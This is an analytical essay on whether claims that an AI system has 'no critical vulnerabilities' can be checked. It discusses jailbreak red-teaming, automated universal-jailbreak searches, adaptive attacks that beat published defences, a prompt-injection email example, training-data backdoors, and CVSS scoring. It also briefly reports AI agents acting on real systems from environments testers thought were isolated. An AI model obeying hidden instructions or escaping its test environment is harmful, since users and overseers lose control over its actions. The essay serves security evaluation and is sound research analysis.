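# Developers' claims that an AI system has no critical vulnerabilities: what they establish and how to check them

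## What the claim says, and why observation cannot prove it

Companies that release AI systems usually publish something about how well those systems withstand attack. Customers read these statements when choosing a product, and governments read them when deciding whether a product may stay on the market. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, gave a fairly careful example in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June 2026. It wrote that no tester had yet found a "universal jailbreak" of Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier. Its own staff, private firms, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a state body that tests advanced models) had attacked the model's defences for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic was responding to a US order that barred foreign nationals from using the model because of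 a reported jailbreak, whose seriousness the two sides disputed.

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its developer meant to prevent, and a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse of a model. Some train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block it when it looks harmful. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few tasks, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of forbidden requests. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers.

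"Critical" means the top band of a severity scale, so it has no fixed meaning unless the developer names the scale. Anthropic did not use the word, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks universal jailbreaks as the most concerning kind. The company's statement of 12 June therefore amounts to saying that testers had found none of the worst flaws of one type, jailbreaks.

### Three readings

"No critical vulnerabilities" can mean that none exist, that none were found, or that the developer has fixed every one it knows of. Each reading requires different evidence.

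If a developer means that no critical vulnerabilities exist, the claim covers every input anyone could send, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing cannot support this, because it only samples those inputs. It would take a proof that covers all cases, and a proof holds only under its assumptions. Anthropic did not claim this much. In the same statement, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably beyond any developer at present, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

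"None were found" is a claim about a search, and the evidence for it is a record of who searched, which version they tested, what access they had, how long they spent, and what less serious vulnerabilities they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report released with the model, contains much of this information. In a public competition, contestants made about 100,000 attempts, which the company equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. However, they were attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards, and they lacked the kind of access that highly automated attacks require. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak.

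UK AISI got further, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they had jailbreaks that sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a whole one. They were still extending the attack when Fable 5 was released. The institute cautioned that these were interim results from a compressed schedule. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes the company's launch-day statement that a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for flaws) had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red-teamers had found none afterwards. Both claims are compatible with the system card, but someone who read only them would not learn that one of the most capable testers already had a partial jailbreak and was working to extend it.

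The claim that no known critical flaw remains unfixed is about the developer's own list of open issues. To check it, an outsider would need the reports the developer received, the severity it gave each one, and the result of retesting after each fix. The claim can be true of a system that has had serious flaws. Government testers once built a universal jailbreak against earlier Anthropic safeguards, and the company responded with a redesign instead of patching the single exploit, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. After such a repair, a developer could truthfully say that no known critical flaw remains unfixed, but not that nobody had ever found one. The claim can also be true of a system that nobody has examined, since the developer's list would be empty. It also excludes zero-days, which by definition the developer doesn't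 know about and which attackers have every reason to keep secret.

Developers mostly have evidence that a search found no critical vulnerabilities, or that they have closed the ones they know about. If they say only that a system has "no critical vulnerabilities", listeners may take this evidence as proof that none exist.

### Where a flaw can sit

An assurance may also cover less of the system than readers assume. An AI system has several layers, and an attacker needs a way through only one.

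The weights, at the bottom, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A flaw in them might be a backdoor. Someone slips doctored texts into the training data, and the model behaves normally until it meets a chosen trigger. Anthropic concedes in the system card that it cannot fully rule out such backdoors, though it knows of no successful case. In October 2025, UK AISI reported joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that this kind of poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

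The safeguards form a layer outside the model's weights. The typical flaw in this layer is a classifier that detects a dangerous request in plain words but misses the same request in an unusual form, and jailbreaks exploit this flaw.

The next component is the software that connects the model to the world, which includes the programs that feed it documents and the tools it uses to send messages or run code. Suppose an assistant can read and send its user's email. A stranger sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, and the assistant follows it. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. The weakness is partly in the model, which failed to distinguish an instruction from a piece of text, and partly in the software, which let it send mail without asking. Classifiers also read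 text, and the government testers whose work Anthropic describes used prompt injection against the safeguards themselves.

Infrastructure is the ordinary computing that supports the system, such as servers, networks and staff accounts. A flaw could be a poorly protected storage account that lets an intruder copy the weights. This would be serious for Fable 5 because it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic supplies only to vetted partners. A thief with the weights would have the model without the classifiers, and so would not need a jailbreak.

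Anthropic's statement covered only the safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave no information about theft of the weights, backdoors or prompt injection, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. A customer whose main worry is the email assistant would learn almost nothing from it.

### Herley's asymmetry

However much testing a developer does, finding no critical vulnerabilities does not prove that none exist. Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, gives the standard explanation in a short paper, *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A bad outcome, such as a successful attack, refutes the claim that a system is secure. If no bad outcome has occurred, we still cannot conclude that the system will avoid one, because the claim covers an unlimited future and the failure may not have happened yet. Herley calls the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes untestable, meaning that no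 observation can show that a system belongs to it.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that by January 2026 more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts had failed to produce a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's newest defences. In February, UK AISI published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The January figures accurately recorded what attackers had tried, but they could not show how the same defences would fare against a method that did not yet exist. In April, according to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

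A claim can be refuted only if it is clear what would disprove it. Herley gives the example of a warning that applies "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", a condition so vague that nobody could show it had been met. "Universal" is somewhat vague too. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Anthropic uses the word in the system card for one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks, and in the statement of 12 June for one that unblocks "a wide range". A jailbreak that unblocked a third of the tasks might count under one wording but not another. Unless a developer sets the threshold beforehand, it can avoid refutation by calling each new finding narrow.

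It follows from Herley's argument that adding a time limit would make such claims testable. The system card has a claim of roughly this kind, that Anthropic expects the Fable 5 classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts. This is more useful than "no tester has found a universal jailbreak", though it sounds weaker, because it specifies an attacker and a duration, and an expert team could prove it wrong within a week. It should, however, give a number of days instead of "several". *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue more generally that security claims should develop through counterexamples, with each successful attack forcing a more exact statement of what the system withstands.

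### Demands that nothing could refute

The second half of Herley's paper, which is quoted less often, applies to a developer's critics. It concerns the claim that a system without measure X is insecure. Refuting that claim would require finding a secure system that lacks X, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no evidence can refute it. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Anyone who holds that such passwords are insecure can reply that the break-in is still to come.

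Security measures accumulate because a new attack, real or imagined, can always justify adding one, while no observation can justify removing one. Nobody can rank the measures, and following all of them may be impossible. Herley cites a calculation that a person with 100 random passwords, a different one for each account as advised, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi.

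The same can happen with AI safeguards. After the June dispute, Anthropic trained an additional classifier that, according to the company's redeployment post, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Users notice this every day, but the absence of a disaster would not show whether the extra blocking was needed. A regulator who insists on proof that no jailbreak exists, or a critic who calls any model without some favoured measure unsafe, holds a position that no test result can change.

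The measures may still be useful. Herley warns against treating the lack of a visible difference as a lack of benefit, using the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. He asks anyone who recommends a measure to say under what conditions it should make an observable difference. One experiment in the system card comes close to doing this. Anthropic used an automated attacker to try to get its models to complete a fixed list of short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. If the rates had been equal, the case for the new safeguards would have been weaker. However, the models differ as well as the safeguards, so the safeguards may not explain all of the difference. The experiment also measures success in a test, which may not correspond to harm in the world.

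### What is different about an AI model

Herley's argument is about security in general and applies as much to passwords as to language models. Three features of AI models make the problem worse.

One difficulty is the range of inputs. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, recall that in 1984 the computer scientist Tony Hoare could describe a program as a logical statement of all its permitted behaviours. That description suits a sorting routine, because one can say in advance what it should do with any list. They argue that it no longer suits programs that accept arbitrary input from people, some of them hostile. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case because it accepts any text in any language, at great length and over many turns.

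There is also no complete specification of what the model must not do. Whether a list is sorted can be checked exactly, but a request to search code for security holes may read the same whether it comes from a defender doing routine work or an attacker taking a first step. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic sorts hacking-related activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and that its safeguards respond differently to each. Anthropic has also published a list of which harms the Fable 5 classifiers are meant to block and which they are not. This helps, but someone still has to decide where a given request falls, and the classifier has only learned an approximation of those decisions from examples. CNAS notes that better data improves the approximation but no model generalises perfectly, so some gap between the intended boundary and the learned one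 always remains. To allow for this gap, the developer also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. A tester who gets one of these requests through has beaten the safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous, and people can reasonably disagree over whether to call that a vulnerability.

The word "fixed" is loose in the same way. A programmer who corrects a faulty length check can often show that the fault is gone for every input. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which is a good result but doesn't show that the technique never works. Anthropic notes in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A developer who says that no known flaw remains unfixed therefore has to say what failure rate counts as fixed.

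Finally, an AI system keeps changing after it is tested. Engineers can compare two versions of ordinary software line by line and see which functions an update touches, but retraining a model changes large numbers of weights together, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours have changed. The safeguards also change separately from the model. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic calls its results on harmful requests a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates the classifiers and the standing instructions more or less independently of the model. When Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July, it had a classifier that the 12 June version lacked. By 1 September it had a successor, Fable 5.1, with its own *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). An update can make test results out of date while leaving old attacks usable with some changes. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers of the June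 safeguards, had built a jailbreak against an earlier version of them and took five days to adapt it to the version that Anthropic launched.

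## How the security of an AI system is analysed

Because a model and its safeguards can change separately, an analyst begins by specifying which system is under test. The analyst then writes a threat model, reviews the design and code, tests the infrastructure, has people and programs red-team the model, runs a bug bounty, attacks the defences with methods designed to defeat them, and retests after every fix. If the developer skips one step, the others may not make up for it, so anyone reading an assurance needs to know which steps the developer took.

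### Version and boundary

A model's name and version number are not enough to identify an AI system, because the same model can behave differently with different classifiers or standing instructions, or with more time to reason before it answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares the safeguards of several companies' models and records the week of testing, the means of access and the reasoning setting for each. It notes that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

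The analyst also has to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. For UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers switched off the classifiers that block hacking by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and simulated every action it took, to see what it would attempt if nothing intervened. This suited their purpose, but the results apply to the model without its classifiers, not to the product that customers use.

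The boundary determines which routes to the model the analysis covers. There may be many, including a public chat site, an interface for programmers, staff tools and systems run for partners. Anthropic overlooked one such route for most of a year.

### The contractor gap

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, not just one model. Anthropic rated the risk of individuals or small groups using its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers, bug bounties and red-teaming to test the classifiers, and manual vetting of users exempt from them.

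Meanwhile, Anthropic had been giving contractors access to its models without the biological-weapons classifiers. The contractors, who get access through outside vendors, converse with the models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises what the company disclosed in its next risk report, on 14 August 2026. The classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received an alert.

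By January, outsiders had tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's newest defences. Their attempts could not have revealed that a contractor needed no jailbreak because the classifiers were not running.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed for signs of harm, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff read only 92 transcripts, so the result depends on how well Sonnet 5 picked out the dangerous conversations.

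The company also raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, and it concedes that the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. It adds that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". A similar issue had already come to light in April, when an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key could be used to access Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.

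More red-teaming of the public product would have found neither problem. A more routine check would probably have exposed the missing classifiers. In this check, testers list every route by which anyone can reach the model, send the same forbidden test request through each one, and see whether the classifier blocks it and the log records it.

### The threat model

A threat model lists the attackers an analyst judges a system against, with their resources and goals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how its members, which are large AI developers, write threat models for hacking. They usually start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on a power grid, and work back to scenarios that name an attacker, a flaw, a technique and the likely damage. They split each attack into the steps it requires and ask which steps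 are hardest for the attacker and whether the AI model would make them easier. They also state their assumptions about the attacker's skill, tools and money. The forum suggests linking each scenario to a test and advises developers to revise the whole threat model as attackers change their methods.

The email assistant from the previous section shows how this narrows the analysis. The attacker is a stranger who wants the contents of the inbox and can send the user a message, but cannot log in or change the software. The attack succeeds only if the assistant reads the message, obeys the instruction hidden in it and sends mail without asking the user. An analyst can test each of these steps. Tests of whether the assistant answers questions about weapons are irrelevant to this threat. If a colleague who edits shared documents might also be hostile, the tests have to cover those documents too.

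A threat model offers no protection against attackers it leaves out. The forum observes that developers' published frameworks concentrate on people with little skill and generally set no thresholds for expert, well-funded groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. It also concedes that the frameworks leave much to each developer's judgement, partly because they use terms such as "significant". Anthropic had missed attackers who get in by taking a job. In a footnote to the August report, the company writes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired by one of its vendors.

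### Design, code and infrastructure

Reviewers next read the plans and the source code. They look for missing checks, excessive permissions and ways around the safeguards, and can find flaws that no outside attacker would come across by chance. A reviewer who asked what Anthropic's internal flag turned off, and who could set it, would have had a good chance of finding the contractor gap. AI systems now do some of this reading, including in projects as large as the Firefox browser and the Linux operating system. But reading code reveals little about the model itself, because nobody can tell from the weights which requests it will refuse. Reviewers also have to choose which components to read and how far to trust those that other companies supply.

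A sound design may still run on badly configured machines, so the infrastructure needs its own tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an example that UK AISI came across while testing whether AI models could break into well-defended systems. The institute built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with help from the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The builders planted no deliberate way in, but a misconfigured router meant that an attacker could make outside connections look as if they came from within the network and so reach protected machines directly.

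The result also depended heavily on the attacker. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run they completed, and the newer of the two typically needed about 15 hours and $168. A developer who had tested the network only with the older model could have truthfully reported that no attack had succeeded. The result may not apply to real companies, because Zero Energy had no staff watching for intruders and an important password protection was off. The NCSC cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

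The analyst should treat the test environment as part of the infrastructure under examination. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several organisations, including UK AISI, acted on real systems during tests, in some cases from environments that the testers had wrongly believed to be isolated. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests.

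### Red-teaming by hand

Expert red-teamers can follow up a strange answer, change their approach and combine weaknesses. The time they need to break the safeguards also roughly indicates how strong those safeguards are. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), UK AISI's fullest public account of this work, states that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. A jailbreak counted only if it reliably drew out forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

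The best-known figures in the report come from tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, in which testers sought help with biological misuse. One system took an expert about 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The other took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The arithmetic is right, but the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended topics.

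The institute's other results vary much more. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. A single model could be far easier to break on other topics than on biology. Safeguards on models with public weights failed very quickly, because an attacker can remove the trained refusals and disable the other safeguards. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the variation mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

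Later results do not simply continue the trend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, which matches CNAS's figure for GPT-5.5. In June, the same institute had only a partial jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 after more than two days. These attacks targeted hacking safeguards, whereas the figures of 10 minutes and seven hours came from tests of biology safeguards. The testers had also gained experience and built new tools in the meantime, so these times should not be treated as a single trend.

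In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, usefully distinguishes a single offensive reply from a universal jailbreak, a method that a person can use repeatedly through the many exchanges that a harmful project requires. An analyst who counts single replies will find many more failures but learn less about serious misuse, while one who counts only universal jailbreaks may miss a narrow jailbreak that is all a particular attacker needs.

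The time experts need to break an AI system is also a flawed measure of its security, because an attack that takes specialists six hours may take a novice weeks, or minutes once somebody posts the method online.

### Red-teaming by machine

Programs can try far more attacks than people can, and they can try the same ones on every model. Timm and colleagues took this approach in the leaderboard they published in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

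The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, which is far too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model, using harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

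To save money, the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in an area and kept it if it worked on at least half. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, with the same threshold. Finally, they tried the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that area. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

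| Model | Found by random search | Found by expert guidance | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks became universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, while none did for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is too wide to be a quirk of the scoring. Expert guidance mostly strengthened attacks at points where random search had already found weaknesses, so an automated search that needed few resources was a fair guide to where the systems were vulnerable.

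The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and for the two models with no universal jailbreaks they are statistical lower bounds. In the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI puts the cost on Grok at $24 for hacking alone and says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked across every area it tested. The paper does not support the second claim. In the paper, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that works in at least one area, and the expert-guided attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

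An attack that worked on a third of the requests would have been excluded at the start and never counted, so the total of zero is compatible with UK AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well on the best-defended systems. They tested only chat, without tools or multi-step tasks, so the results are weak evidence about the security of an assistant that reads email.

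The automated scoring adds another uncertainty. People checked 600 responses and found that the scorer had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. If the misses were evenly spread, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the final test. Timm and colleagues accept that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that this would not change the ranking. That seems right for the two weak models but is harder to judge for the strong ones. The Claude and GPT models in the check had rarely been jailbroken in early runs, so there were probably few real jailbreaks for the scorer to miss.

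FAR.AI warns that passing its test does not make a model secure. It describes its standard as a minimum, and holds that a model which fails can be broken in ways that better engineering would have prevented. This is the right way to use such a test, because a failure is strong evidence of a problem, but a pass rules out only easy and familiar attacks.

### Bug bounties

Red-teamers employed for a few weeks tend to have similar training and a fixed list of aims. A bug bounty brings in people with other habits, and it can continue after release. Outsiders can also notice problems that the developer has missed. Anthropic learned of its API-key leak only through an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks. It then contained the leak within 90 minutes.

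However, the rules influence what participants look for. If the company pays only for universal jailbreaks, someone with a narrow one has little reason to report it. If the bounty covers only the public product, nobody will examine the contractor platform. Someone who finds a serious flaw may also prefer to keep it or sell it. The developer's choices of prize, scope, required proof and level of access therefore all affect how much evidence a lack of reports provides. For example, the limits on access in the public contest on Claude Opus 4.8 made it a much weaker test than its 100,000 attempts suggest.

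The terms for reporting vulnerabilities are less settled for AI systems than for ordinary software. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC published a post on how far the methods for disclosing software vulnerabilities could work for AI safeguards.

### Attacking the defence itself

All the methods so far can make a defence look stronger than it is if the attackers do not adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how large this effect can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed and refined it through repeated attempts.

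| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% success, against as little as 1% for older, fixed attacks |
| | RPO | 96–98% success |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% success |
| | StruQ | success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% success, against 2% for fixed attacks |
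| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% success |
| | PIGuard | 71% success |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | model diverted to the attacker's task, with over 80% accuracy |
| | MELON | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The original evaluations had looked good because they did not test the defences against strong attacks tailored to them. Many researchers had used collections of old jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models. Some had also trained their defences on similar examples, so the test resembled the training. Others had used automated attacks, but these were general-purpose, had small computing budgets and were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that specialists in fooling image classifiers had learned the same lesson about a decade earlier, when simple variants of known attacks kept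 breaking defences published at leading conferences.

Hiding the design of the MELON defence from the attacker lowered the attack's success rate from 95% to 76%. That is some protection, but not much for a defence whose hidden check was supposed to catch the attack. Analysts should generally assume that attackers will learn how a defence works.

The team also organised an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This suggests that a developer who relies on automated attacks alone will miss some flaws. It doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the automated search, because the contestants' results were combined.

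Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They assumed attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not be able to see. They also used different tests for different defences, so the percentages are not a sound basis for ranking them. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop casual misuse, a point the researchers make about filters.

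It is less clear how far the findings apply to the best commercial systems, which combine several defences. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined multiple filters, but Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences. The closest thing to a follow-up is UK AISI's automated attack of February 2026, which suggests that layers increase the effort an attack takes without making one impossible. A developer should therefore report whether an adaptive attack succeeded and how much effort it took.

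The analyst also has to decide what an attack must achieve to count as successful. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research had suggested that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which would make some successful attacks less dangerous than they look. According to Timm and colleagues, newer work indicates that this decline disappears as models become more capable.

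### Retesting after a fix

After the developer repairs a flaw, somebody has to attack the system again. The easiest retest repeats the reported attack, but this is the kind of fixed test that made the 12 defences look strong. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked well-known jailbreaks word for word, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas. A good retest does the same with the reported flaw, ideally with the help of the person who found it. Davies says his team worked this way with OpenAI and Anthropic, reporting attacks and then helping the companies to fix them.

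Fixed tests are still useful for comparing one version with the next. The *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group, measures how often a system gives acceptable answers to hazardous requests, first without attacks and then under publicly known jailbreaks, with the same graders each time. If the difference between the two rates grows after an update, something has got worse. If it stays small, the developer knows that familiar attacks still fail, but has learned little about new ones.

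The analyst must also choose how widely to retest, because a new version may be better in one area and worse in another. Timm and colleagues tested both Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert-guided attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall on Grok 4.5. An analyst who retested only biology would have seen only the improvement.

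## Deciding which flaws count as critical

Somebody has to rate the severity of each flaw that testing finds. A claim that a system has no "critical" vulnerabilities depends on those ratings as much as on the testing. The security industry has had a common scale for flaws in ordinary software for nearly two decades. Several organisations have proposed scales for jailbreaks, but the industry has not settled on one.

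### How CVSS works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

Under version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about the flaw. Three concern damage: how much the attacker can read (confidentiality, C), alter (integrity, I) and put out of action (availability, A). Four concern difficulty: whether the attack works over a network (AV), whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (AC), whether the attacker needs an account (PR), and whether another person has to do something first (UI). The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Each answer has a fixed value, and if the damage does not spread, the formulas are:

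Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

Suppose a stranger can take complete control of the server behind the email assistant by sending it a message. Total loss counts as 0.56 for each of the three kinds of damage, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The attack works over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77) and requires no account (0.85). The last value is 0.62 if a user has to do something for the attack to work and 0.85 if not.

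| | Without user action | With user action |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84 |
| Sum | 9.76 | 8.71 |
| Score | 9.8 (critical) | 8.8 (high) |

Suppose a stranger can take over a server by emailing an AI assistant. If the assistant reads every message as it arrives, the flaw is critical. If it reads mail only when the user asks for a summary, the analyst scoring the flaw has to decide whether such an everyday request counts as user action, which would bring the rating below critical. A developer who counts it can truthfully report no critical vulnerabilities, even though the stranger can still take over the server. Analysts normally publish the judgements behind a score with it, as a line of abbreviations called a vector, so an outsider can see which one lowered the rating.

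Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, would make this judgement easier. It divides user action into passive (ordinary use of the product) and active (a deliberate step, such as dismissing a warning). It also separates damage to the flawed system from damage to other systems, and has an optional entry for danger to human safety. Analysts now get the score from a calculator based on experts' rankings of groups of similar flaws, rather than from a short formula. The critical band still begins at 9.0.

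Even a correct CVSS score is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the basic score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. It cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework that considers more context. A developer's system with no flaws rated critical may therefore still have a medium-severity one that attackers regularly exploit.

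### Why CVSS fits jailbreaks badly

CVSS measures damage to computer systems, while the harm from a jailbreak usually comes from what the user does with the model's answer. Someone who gets a model to help with hacking a hospital has not stolen the developer's data or disrupted its servers. If an analyst therefore enters no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, even a universal jailbreak scores zero under version 3.1. The analyst could instead treat the defeat of a safeguard as a loss of integrity, but the score would then depend on that interpretation and not on what the attacker obtained.

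CVSS also doesn't consider whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. This matters little for a flaw in a company's server, because the attacker wants that company's data, but it matters a great deal for a jailbreak that produces advice available from a search engine.

The consequences also depend on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber argues that the same jailbreak poses a completely different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can act on a company's production systems without supervision. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft takes a similar view and would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone.

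CVSS still works for the servers and much of the software around a model. A claim about a whole AI system therefore needs at least two severity scales, and the developer should say which one it used for each part.

### The Fable 5 dispute

The lack of an agreed scale for jailbreaks became a practical problem in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was.

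Researchers at Amazon had found that they could prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report and, on 12 June, issued an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

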